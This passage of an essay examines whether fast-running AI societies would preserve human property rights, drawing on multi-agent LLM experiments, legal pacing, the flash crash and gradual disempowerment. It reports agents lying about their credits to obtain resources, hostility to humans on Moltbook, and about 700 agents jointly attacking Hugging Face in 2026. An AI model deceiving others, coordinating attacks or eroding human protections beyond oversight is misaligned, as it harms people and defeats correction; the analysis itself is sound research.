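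Speed helped businesses only because the buyers were biased toward the first offer, which was not necessarily better. The bias may be easy to fix, for instance by making assistants wait for several offers before choosing. *PriceBench* (2026), a later test of AI booking agents, requires a model to overcome this bias before testing for its other preferences. If nobody fixed the bias, AI businesses would have a reason to buy speed even when it did not benefit their customers.

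### What selection for speed would do to protections for humans

Selection for speed would change who runs a digital society, even if it had no effect on what they valued. In Hanson's scenario, the fastest ems are bosses, negotiators and political leaders, the people most likely to interpret or amend a norm that protects humans. The typical speed may therefore understate how fast politics moves. If leaders ran one speed clump above the rest, at *s* = 8,000, they would go through 320 generations of 25 subjective years in a calendar year. At Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation, the chance of expropriation in that year would be 80%, compared with 18% at *s* = 1,000. This calculation assumes that generations of leaders pass in subjective time. Evidence from human surveys makes that doubtful for leaders who never retire.

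Voting could widen the gap. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, presumably because anyone could gain votes by making copies. Weighting votes by speed seems feasible to him. An em at *s* = 1,000 would then have a thousand times the vote of a human, and a million times the vote of an em that had retired to a thousandth of human speed. Slow retirees need long-lasting property rights as much as humans do, so humans might have expected their help in defending those rights, but with so little voting power the retirees could give much less of it.

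Selection for speed does not make minds hostile to humans. A fast em can respect a woman's right to her dividends as easily as a slow one can, and winning a race to market is not evidence of its views on property. Competition would select against respect for property rights only if minds that respected them did worse than minds that violated them, which depends on how much they give up by respecting them.

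Suppose two groups of digital minds start with equal amounts of hardware, and paying humans their dividends makes one group grow 1% less each month. That group's share of the hardware would fall from 50% to 47% after a year, 35% after five years and 0.2% after fifty. If the payments slowed its growth by only 0.01% a month, it would still have more than 48% after fifty years. The speed-up factor does not appear in this calculation, because factories produce hardware in calendar time. Assadi adds that selection needs fairly stable technology to run to completion, since what is advantageous at one level of technology may not be at the next. An economy that doubled every month might change too fast for any one practice to become dominant, but selection could resume once growth slowed.

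Norms that make digital minds wait for humans are much more vulnerable to competition. A rule that a builder must consult the human neighbours and give them a week to reply costs almost nothing, but at *s* = 1,000 that week is 19 subjective years. A rival that skipped the consultation could design the building, sign up the tenants and claim the next site before the neighbours had answered. If every competitor has to wait the same week, the rule gives nobody a lead, so its survival would depend on whether any rival could avoid it by moving somewhere it did not apply.

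## How norms form and drift among language-model agents

A rule that takes time or money from digital minds lasts only while enough of them follow it. Experiments on groups of language-model agents give some early evidence of how such minds adopt and drop shared rules. An agent here is a language model that acts repeatedly and reads a written record of earlier events before each move. Most of the experiments are small, and they concern words, game tokens and fishing limits, not human property.

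### A naming game among 24 agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of one language model play a naming game, a standard way of studying how a group settles on a word. Each play had four steps:

1. A program picked two agents at random.
2. Each agent saw ten letters in shuffled order, along with a record of its last five plays.
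3. Both chose a letter at the same time. They gained 100 points each if the letters matched and lost 50 each if they did not.
4. The result went into both records, and the program picked another pair.

The instructions described a game between two players. They did not mention a group, and nobody earned anything for agreement across it.

At first most pairs failed to match. An agent almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a failure. In a two-letter version with Meta's Llama 3.1, agents repeated after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of failures. A letter that got slightly ahead therefore appeared in more records, produced more matches and moved further ahead. In three of the four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents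 needed about as many rounds as groups of 24.

In the team's later work, a round contains as many plays as there are agents. If the same holds here, 15 rounds are 360 plays, or 30 for each agent. If each choice takes 100 tokens and pairs play one after another, a convention would form in 12 minutes at 50 tokens a second and in 48 seconds at 750. Nothing in the game waits for humans or the physical world, so a faster model shortens the whole process in proportion.

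### Biases that appear only in a group

Some letters won much more often than others, although they should have won about equally often if they were equivalent. The difference arose partly because some models favoured certain letters from the start. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A. But groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 agents also favoured some letters, even though these models showed no clear initial preference among the ten letters in the main experiment.

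Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this effect in Llama 3.1 with two letters, Q and M. On its first play, the model chose M 50.8% of the time, which showed no clear preference over 10,000 trials. By the third play, it chose M 56.3% of the time. The model was treating mirror-image histories differently, which a test of its first choice would not have revealed. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

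Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) followed up with larger groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then ran the game with simple programs that followed those probabilities. This made it practical to simulate groups of many thousands. Running the game with the models themselves gave very similar results.

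The experiments used eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. Talking in a group could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Larger groups were more predictable. As groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" grew, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100%. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

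A developer who tests one digital mind's attitude to human property might therefore learn little about what a million copies would agree on. Testing a large enough group could be a much better guide, if norms with real stakes develop the way conventions about words do.

Flint and colleagues also derived an equation for very large groups. Let *xₖ* be the share of agents with history *k*, and let *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) be the chance that an agent with history *i* has history *k* after playing one with history *j*. Then

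d*xₖ*/d*t* = −*xₖ* + Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢxⱼPₖ*(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts agents leaving history *k*, and the sum counts agents arriving at it. A norm has settled when the two balance for every history. For most pairs of words, this happened only when everyone used the same word. Large groups of Llama agents never agreed on a word for the pairs "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", and the share of agents using each word kept changing. Norms among language models can therefore keep changing without an outside shock, although this was the exception.

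### How many dissenters it takes

Once a group had agreed on a letter, it usually kept using that letter until something disturbed the group. To test how many dissenters a convention could withstand, Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups in full agreement and added agents that always played the other letter. The group used a mixture of the two letters until the number of dissenters passed a threshold, after which everyone switched. In experiments with people, this threshold has been about 25% of the group, and in theoretical models it ranges from 10% to 40%.

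Among language models, the share of dissenters needed to overturn a group's norm ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents) to 67% (16 agents in a group of 24 Llama 2 agents). The letter that groups tended to choose anyway was harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any dissenters.

For most of the models, a reversal counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. Fast minds would have more rounds in each calendar day. But an agent loses nothing by changing a letter. With a protection for human property, some minds would gain by ending it, and any that depend on similar rights would have a reason to keep it, so its tipping point could be higher or lower.

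The differences between models matter for societies that replace their members with new versions. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 came from the same company and had the same number of parameters, yet one kept a convention until a dissenter appeared and the other abandoned it without one. An update could therefore make a norm much less stable even if the new version gave the same answers as the old one when questioned alone.

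### Whether the models are repeating their training data

Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, including papers about games like this one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents may agree on a letter because their training data covers how such games are supposed to end. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the rules resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating the move as the best response to a match. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

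Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code makes convergence likely, because it narrows an agent's stock of words to the successful one after a match. They think researchers would need an entirely new game or strict control over the training data to rule out memorized results.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the narrowing rule is a standard part of naming games and does not by itself produce agreement across a group. If every pair stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would stick to different letters. When asked whether they faced one player or a whole population, every model tested wrongly said one player. This counts against recall, because most published work on naming games concerns populations.

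Their best evidence is that the groups did things that don't fit the supposed script. A player who knows that repeating a successful move is best should not give in to a few dissenters, and Llama 3.1 should not spontaneously abandon a settled letter. The biases also differed between models that have probably read much of the same literature. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a serious problem in other games. In informal trials of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, most models generated text stating that they were relying on published research.

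The reply is more convincing about which letter wins than about why the agents agree on a letter at all. Removing the payoff that makes the game recognisable is one way to reduce this doubt. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) uses a version with made-up labels and no reward, played by groups of 2 to 32 agents running GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5.

The objection is very damaging to experiments that use agents as stand-ins for people. It matters less when the question is how AI agents behave, because agents in a real digital society would also have training data. But human writing covers only a few thousand years, and all of it comes from societies that ran at human speed. Agents that follow patterns from these texts might behave quite differently once their society has gone beyond anything the texts describe.

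### Cooperation over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment in which agents passed strategies to their successors. Each agent started with 10 units and was repeatedly paired with others. In each pair, the donor could give up some units, and the recipient got twice as many. An agent does better by keeping its own units, even though all the agents would do better if everyone gave. After each game, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors.

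*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports, in a review of the results, that cooperation rose over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and did not rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 agents. The norm therefore moved in opposite directions depending on the model, even though the rules and the kind of inheritance were the same.

Selection may have favoured generous or selfish strategies, or new agents may have shifted the advice in one direction each time they rewrote it, regardless of which agents had survived. The original design cannot separate these two causes, so *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* adds a comparison condition without selection. Drift through rewriting would be a danger to humans even without competition. If digital minds restated a protection for human property once per generation for 2,000 generations, and each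 restatement had a 99.9% chance of keeping its meaning, the original meaning would have about a 14% chance of surviving.

### Agents that write their own laws

Experiments in which agents can change written rules are closer to politics. *Project Sid* (2024) put agents in the video game Minecraft and had them pay tax into shared chests. Each run lasted 1,200 seconds. Agents began commenting on the constitution at 300 seconds, voted on amendments at 420 and received the new text at 600, before five more rounds of tax collection. Three agents campaigned throughout for higher or lower taxes, and some runs had a fixed constitution for comparison. The researchers chose the timetable, so the five minutes between the first comments and the new law do not show how quickly agents would legislate on their own.

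In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules that a computer search had found in advance. In one game, six agents running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B received 10 tokens a turn for 40 turns. Tokens contributed to a shared pool grew by half before the program divided the pool equally. The agents could propose amendments every ten turns and adopted them by majority vote.

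The computer search found a harsh rule under which everyone had to contribute all 10 tokens, and players had to spend a token to punish anyone who did not. Groups scored 0.472 under this rule on an index of productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.376 under rules the agents wrote themselves. In 30 runs across three games, the agents never proposed that players pay to punish one another, although one of their rules set a 5% penalty for low contributions.

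Niranjani and colleagues then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter, which made every contribution wasteful. The fixed rule still forced agents to contribute and became the worst option, scoring 0.477. Groups that wrote their own rules adjusted and scored 0.536. That flexibility would be bad for humans if their protection depended on their usefulness. A digital legislature that followed its incentives closely might respect human property while humans controlled the power stations, then repeal the protection once they did not. A fixed rule would still apply then, but it would disadvantage digital minds and give them a growing reason to get rid of it.

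### Laws that hide who loses

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a lake. Each needs seven fish a round for up to 12 rounds. The remaining fish double between rounds, up to the lake's capacity. Agents can write laws as short computer programs, and a law that wins a majority stays in force. Rehm ran each version of the experiment 40 times, five times with each of eight models.

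When fish were plentiful, lawmaking seemed to help. The share of runs that finished without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, though this gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell until it could feed only four agents, and 2.5% of runs with lawmaking finished without anyone starving.

Agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it. Before each vote, they saw a preview of what the law would do. Across all three versions of the lake, laws whose preview named the member to be expelled passed 1.6% of the time. When a law would expel someone only under a later condition, the preview named nobody, and 7.1% of these laws passed. To test whether the preview caused this difference, Rehm put versions of one law to agents from all eight models. It passed 8% of the time when the preview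 named the member and 55% when the expulsion came later. The gap remained when voters saw the full program, even though most of them correctly described the expulsion in their own words.

A protection for humans could weaken in the same way. A law that took one woman's dividends would have to identify her, but she could also lose them under a general law that makes shares lapse unless their owner confirms them within one subjective year. At *s* = 1,000, she would have less than nine hours to respond.

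Agents were less willing to expel anyone when the group had savings. When the harshest version started with 100 units in a common treasury, agents almost never proposed expelling a member, and all five survived in ten of the 40 runs. This fits the view that digital minds would tolerate humans' claims more easily in a rich economy, where those claims take a small share.

In Rehm's experiment, adding a single sentence to the instructions could move agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The votes therefore reveal little about fixed values, since they measure what agents do under particular instructions. Whoever writes the instructions for a digital society could have more influence over its norms than generations of debate.

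### Fifteen days in five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports longer simulations run for Emergence AI, a company that builds agent systems. Five towns of ten agents each ran for 15 days with live news and weather. All five had the same constitution, which banned theft, violence, arson and deception, and agents could change the rules with 70% of the vote. The towns were meant to differ only in their models. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

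| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 |

The Claude town kept adding rules throughout a peaceful run. At that pace, a society would match Norway's 316 constitutional changes in about five months. The town's agents cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, perhaps because they were ten copies of one model and found one another's ideas reasonable. But a body that approves almost everything might also approve a harmful amendment.

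No Claude agent in that town committed theft, violence or arson. But the town had 18 confirmed cases of deception over credits, the most of any town. Typically, an agent with credits to spare told others that it had none and was about to shut down, and asked them to send some. The constitution banned deception as clearly as theft, and nobody had repealed either rule, but the ban on theft had much more effect on what agents did.

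Akkil and colleagues also report "normative drift", in which agents behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a town of their own and 0.4% in the mixed town. The comparison is weak, because everyone in the Grok town was dead within four days and its agents may have been under much greater pressure. Claude's rate rose from zero to 0.04%, but that was three violations in 8,168 actions. The results come from one representative run of each town, although repeated runs had broadly similar outcomes.

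The general course of each town was clear within a week. Crimes kept accumulating in the Gemini town until the end, while the mixed town's total rose quickly and then levelled off. The survivors there may have learned restraint, or there may just have been fewer agents left to commit crimes.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and made it possible to observe agents' norms outside a laboratory. Agents post, comment and vote in Reddit-style topical communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) calls it the largest lasting agent-only society open to public view. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) cites figures from Moltbook's home page of more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. If the post count is roughly accurate, well over a million agents had never written a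 post.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 of the agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to approval from others, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced those norms in other communities too. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that a tenth of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. A few popular posts might therefore have a large effect on what other agents learn to write.

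*Form Without Function* (2026) describes two studies that disagree about how the agents treated humans and one another. Manik and Wang examined 39,026 posts and found that about 18% encouraged some action but that toxic replies were rare, which they took as a sign of self-regulation. Riegler and Gautam examined 19,802 posts and found widespread hostility to humans, coordinated groups of bots and attempts to manipulate other agents. Both could be right, since agents might be polite to one another while complaining about people.

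*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that safety towards humans must decay in any closed society of agents that learn from one another. In its mathematical model, the probability that the society behaves safely falls as the agents adapt to their own output without fresh information about human values. The paper supports the model with examples from Moltbook's records, such as agents whose safety limits had weakened over long exchanges.

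Many of Moltbook's agents work for people as assistants or programmers, and their owners can correct or replace them, so Moltbook is not closed in the way this argument requires. Hand-picked examples also cannot establish a rate of decay. The argument fits a fast digital society better, because at *s* = 1,000 an agent that spoke with the same human every calendar day would wait 2.7 subjective years between conversations. Even such a society could keep original texts or unchanged copies of its founders to consult, as in the proposal to restart enforcers from their approved state.

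Human involvement also makes the posts hard to interpret. An agent that writes a hostile post may have absorbed the attitude from others, which would be drift, but it may instead have written the post because its owner asked for it or because hostile posts attract votes.

### What counts as time in these experiments

Societies of fast minds would be more dangerous to humans if the pace of norm change depended on the number of exchanges rather than on calendar time. The table compares the studies on this point.

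| Study | Length | What change is measured against | Whether norms settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | 30 rounds for most reversals | Interactions | Usually |
| Flint and colleagues | Up to 1,000 rounds | Interactions | Usually, with two exceptions in Llama |
| *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* | 10 generations | Generations | Direction depended on the model |
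| Niranjani and colleagues | 40 or 80 turns | Turns, with amendments every ten | Rules followed incentives |
| Rehm | Up to 12 rounds | Rounds | Too short to tell |
| Akkil and colleagues | 15 days | Calendar days | Broad pattern fixed within a week |
| Feng and colleagues | One month | Calendar days | Communities converged |

In most laboratory studies, the researchers decided when rules could change. Agents in *NomicLaw* (2025) propose and vote on laws for five rounds per case. The simulated legislature in *Law in Silico* (2025) reviews its laws at set intervals, and agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) carry a norm chosen by vote into the next round. In these designs, a faster model would reach the same number of votes sooner, but the studies don't show whether it would hold more or fewer votes if it could set the schedule.

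The simulated towns let agents propose laws at any time, but the agents acted slowly. If the two Claude agents in the mixed town were active throughout, each acted about once every five minutes. None of these studies ran the same community at two speeds, so they cannot separate the effects of subjective time from those of calendar time.

The runs are also short compared with the periods that matter to a human. Even if agents thought 300 times faster than people, they would experience only about 12 subjective years in 15 days, while a digital mind at *s* = 1,000 would experience 50,000 in fifty calendar years. The naming-game agents remembered only five plays, so their apparent loyalty to a convention is based on very little history. The underlying models did not learn during the runs, and only the text they read changed. A society that retrained its members on their own history could drift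 in ways that were not possible in these experiments.

Most groups also consisted of copies of one model. Such groups resemble Hanson's clans, but they cannot show how norms form between minds that differ. Even the mixed town used only four models, whose makers probably trained them on much of the same human writing.

### Norms that protect outsiders

The rules in these experiments mostly protect the agents that live under them. An agent that votes to expel a neighbour might be expelled next, and Rehm found that agents in seven of the eight models were less willing to approve their own expulsion laws when the preview named them instead of a peer. With Qwen 3.5 122B, approval was 3% when the preview named the agent itself and 85% when it named a peer. This self-interest would not protect humans in a fast digital society, because no digital mind could become a human and a law aimed at humans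 would therefore never apply to its author.

Moltbook provides some evidence about attitudes to outsiders, but its agents cannot repeal a human's rights. None of the lawmaking experiments included someone who owned a share of the common resource but had no vote.

Rehm's fishery could test this with a small change. When fish are plentiful, the lake yields 50 a round and the five agents need 35, so they could give seven to an outside owner and have eight left. In the harshest version, the lake yields only 28, and every fish given to the owner would bring the agents closer to starvation. Researchers could test whether the agents keep giving the owner fish as the yield falls, and whether they stop sooner when the ballot does not mention the owner. They could also replace the agents with a newer model halfway through. Running a thousand rounds instead of twelve would better show whether the agents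 eventually stop giving fish even when they are plentiful.

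## Whether humans can notice and answer change at machine speed

Humans who depend on a protection could defend it if they learned in time that digital minds were weakening it. But they would need calendar time to notice the change, understand it, agree on a response and act. If this took a week, digital minds running at *s* = 1,000 would experience about 19 subjective years in the meantime. A digital society that averaged one upheaval per century of its own time would have a 17% chance of an upheaval before humans responded.

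### The pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. David Collingridge described the dilemma behind it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early days of the car, for example, a British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would help much, and preferred technologies that people can correct cheaply once they discover a mistake.

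Fast minds would shorten the time between discovering a problem and being stuck with it. If a digital society took 30 subjective years to build its economy around a new practice, the practice would go from untested to entrenched in 11 calendar days at *s* = 1,000.

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argues that law is slowing down while technology speeds up. Legislatures deadlock, regulators struggle to revise old rules, and court cases drag on. As a result, some technologies are subject to obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, quoted in The Bridge (2018), says "There has always been a pacing problem", but he worries that the pace of change has increased sharply.

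Other scholars think this account underrates existing law. Before Marchant's chapter appeared, Lyria Bennett Moses had distinguished several legal problems that a new technology may create in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007): it may need a special rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or an old rule may have lost its purpose. Often a new technology creates none of these problems. Existing theft law, for example, already covers someone who steals with a drone, so the legislature doesn't need to act.

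Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, likewise treat law and technology as shaping each other. They discuss when to extend existing law, make new law or reassess a whole legal regime. Courts can often extend existing law without waiting for a legislature. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that the greater danger is a hasty response that makes the law less general and less durable.

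General principles would help humans in a digital society too. A ban on taking a person's property by deception would cover even a new kind of fraud. But a victim would still have to bring a case, and a judge would have to decide it. A human court that took three years would rule 3,000 subjective years after the fraud. Digital judges could decide much sooner, but a broad principle would leave them more room for reinterpretation than a detailed rule, which would go out of date sooner.

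### Four delays

If the four steps happen one after another, the delay that digital minds experience is

subjective delay = *s* × (noticing + understanding + agreeing + acting)

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 illustrates each step. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on 14 October, analysts identified them the next day, and President Kennedy heard on the 16th. He and his advisers debated in secret until the 22nd, when he announced a naval blockade that took effect on the 24th. Noticing and understanding took two days, agreeing took six and acting took two. At *s* = 1,000, this ten-day response would have taken 27 subjective years, and instant detection and analysis would have saved only five and a half of them. Missiles had been arriving since September, so the full delay in noticing was several weeks.

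William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the Cuban missile crisis in a thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They imagine a century of technological and political change happening in ten years, while human decisions take as long as ever. In an interview, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, MacAskill says that the Manhattan Project would then have begun only three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The missile crisis would have lasted a little over a day instead of 13. Robert Kennedy, who advised the president during the crisis, later said that with only 24 hours they would probably have taken much more aggressive and riskier actions. Many of the advisers favoured air strikes at first and moved towards a blockade during the week, which supports his view.

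The thought experiment assumes only a tenfold speed-up. At *s* = 1,000, digital minds could go through 13 days of deliberation in 19 minutes. MacAskill accepts that building and experiments would slow some kinds of change, and he hopes AI could help people make decisions. If slow steps limited digital politics to ten times its present pace, as in the bottleneck formula with *f* = 0.9, a week's delay would put humans only ten weeks of political change behind. Humans could cope with that, though they might make worse decisions under the pressure.

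### The EU AI Act

Human lawmaking usually takes much longer than a crisis does. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act now includes rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the Commission's powers to enforce those rules took effect in August 2026.

| Stage | Dates | Calendar years | Subjective years at *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From proposal to political agreement | April 2021 to December 2023 | 2.63 | 2,630 |
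| From agreement to entry into force | December 2023 to August 2024 | 0.65 | 650 |
| From entry into force to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2024 to August 2026 | 2.00 | 2,000 |
| Total | April 2021 to August 2026 | 5.28 | 5,280 |

The total leaves out most of the time spent noticing and understanding, because the Commission had already published a policy paper on AI in February 2020. But much of the last stage was a deliberate delay, because legislators wanted to give companies time to comply. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the enforcement powers.

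The original proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, with more urgency after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That surprise came 19 months after the proposal. At *s* = 1,000, digital minds would live through nearly 1,600 subjective years in those 19 months, and a legislature would probably be amending its text for a society that had already changed again.

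Some of the Act's duties will take longer still. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date replaced a deadline that was six days away, 2 August 2026, and the 16-month delay equals about 1,330 subjective years at *s* = 1,000. Yet the same institutions that took years over the Act amended it, with a deadline close, about eight months after the Commission proposed the change in November 2025.

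### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of the loss in about twenty minutes. Both human and computer traders took part. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators approved new trading halts for individual shares five weeks later but did not publish their full report until 30 September. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

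People could therefore act before they fully understood what had happened, and they could undo some of the damage because the exchanges knew who had traded and had the authority to cancel the trades. A slow response can still protect humans if it restores what they lost. A woman whose dividends stopped for a year might recover them all if the assets still existed and digital minds obeyed the court.

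Much shorter crashes are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted any run of at least ten consecutive price moves in the same direction that changed the price by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, at least a dozen per trading day. A later version appeared in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

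A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a danger and react. The statistical pattern of price crashes changed at durations of around 650 milliseconds, and that of price spikes at around 950. Johnson and colleagues interpret this change as the point where humans stop taking part and machines alone set prices. They had no data on who made the trades and acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

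Their model suggests why markets run entirely by machines might be less stable. Very fast programs have to be simple, so many end up following the same few strategies and trading in the same direction. Doubling the number of traders increases typical price swings by at most 41% when there are more strategies than traders, but doubles them when there are fewer. A digital society of copies of a few hundred people might be prone to similar crowding, but the model is about trading and nobody has tested it on politics.

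Even a very quick observer may get the information late. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) shows half a second of trading in one company's shares in which successive trades reached the market-wide record in batches, so an outsider watching that record would have seen several trades arrive at once.

### The Hugging Face incident

In a more recent case, AI agents acted together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) and Fortune's coverage that month. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August. METR counted about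 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack, and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged between them.

A person who read one message or file every minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 days to read 70,000. Investigators can divide the work, or they can search for important passages if they know what to look for.

The table compares some of these delays.

| Human response | Calendar time | Subjective time at *s* = 1,000 |
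|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure, from the start of the Hugging Face attack | 5 days | 14 years |
| OpenAI's attribution to its own agents | 9 days | 25 years |
| New trading halts after the flash crash | 35 days | 96 years |
| METR's report on the Hugging Face attack | 46 days | 126 years |
| Official report on the flash crash | 147 days | about 400 years |
| Postponement of the EU's high-risk rules, from proposal to entry into force | about 8 months | 680 years |

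A company may know about an attack before it discloses it, so the time to public disclosure is an upper limit on the delay in noticing. All of these cases also had an obvious event to investigate. Human institutions can move faster still in an emergency. In March 1933 the United States Congress received a law to rescue the banks, passed it and sent it to the president in one day. At *s* = 1,000 a day would be 2.7 subjective years, perhaps quick enough to stop a slow constitutional change but too slow to stop a coup.

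### Why erosion is harder to see than a breach

If a digital legislature seized human property in a single vote, the seizure would have a date, a text and a large group of people with the same complaint. Erosion of property rights may produce none of these, because the protective law can remain unrepealed while courts and officials weaken the protection it gives.

Courts can weaken a legal protection by reinterpreting it, without changing its text. The United States Constitution forbids states to pass laws that weaken contracts, but in 1934, during the Depression, the Supreme Court allowed Minnesota to postpone foreclosures on people who had fallen behind on their mortgages. Lenders could then rely less on the Constitution's protection. Many people would think the decision humane, and a digital court might have equally attractive reasons for limiting what human shareholders can collect.

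Governments can also leave a law unenforced. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred the states from denying people the vote because of their race. Southern states then kept most Black citizens from voting for generations, until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 brought effective enforcement. Those 95 years would be five weeks at *s* = 1,000. The victims knew that officials were denying them the vote, but they lacked the power to make anyone act.

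Humans might also be unable to read the record. The American government's daily journal of regulations and official notices runs to around 80,000 pages in a typical recent year. A digital government that published as much per subjective year would produce 80 million pages per calendar year at *s* = 1,000. Reading them all would take more than 1,300 people, each working 2,000 hours a year and spending two minutes on a page. AI monitors working for humans could read much faster, but humans would then have to trust the monitors.

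However, speed could make some erosion easier to notice. Suppose digital courts reduce the value of a protection by 1% each subjective year. In a human society, people might get used to such a small loss. At *s* = 1,000, 82 subjective years pass between monthly reviews, so the protection would lose more than half its value in a month. Anyone who measured it would notice the fall, but most of the damage would already have happened.

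### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. People now influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP. If AI did most of this work, governments and firms would have much less need to keep people content.

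Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might not notice in time that they are losing influence. The economy could grow quickly while humans had less say in what it produced. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI advisers to propose laws, write them and explain what they meant. People could receive better public services while becoming less able to change them.

Trying to solve one part of the problem could make another part worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Those people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. States that rely on oil income already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

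Cultural change could also weaken people's resistance. Societies learn from experience to recognise dangers such as spam and online propaganda. Kulveit and colleagues call these learned defences "cultural antibodies". AI could produce new kinds of persuasion before people have learned to resist the old ones. Bostrom and Shulman warn that important norms may be fragile when AI shapes culture and propaganda. They think societies may have to deliberately protect the conditions for stability and reflection.

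### Whether gradual change leaves time to respond

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replies that gradual problems are less urgent than a sudden takeover because people can study them as they develop. He also questions the economic argument, because all income goes to the human owners of capital if AI systems earn no wages, and humans can tax AI systems that do. Davidson expects ownership to become very concentrated, but sees little reason why the people who control leading governments and AI companies would lose power too. He guesses that, if AI systems reliably do what people want, total human disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals.

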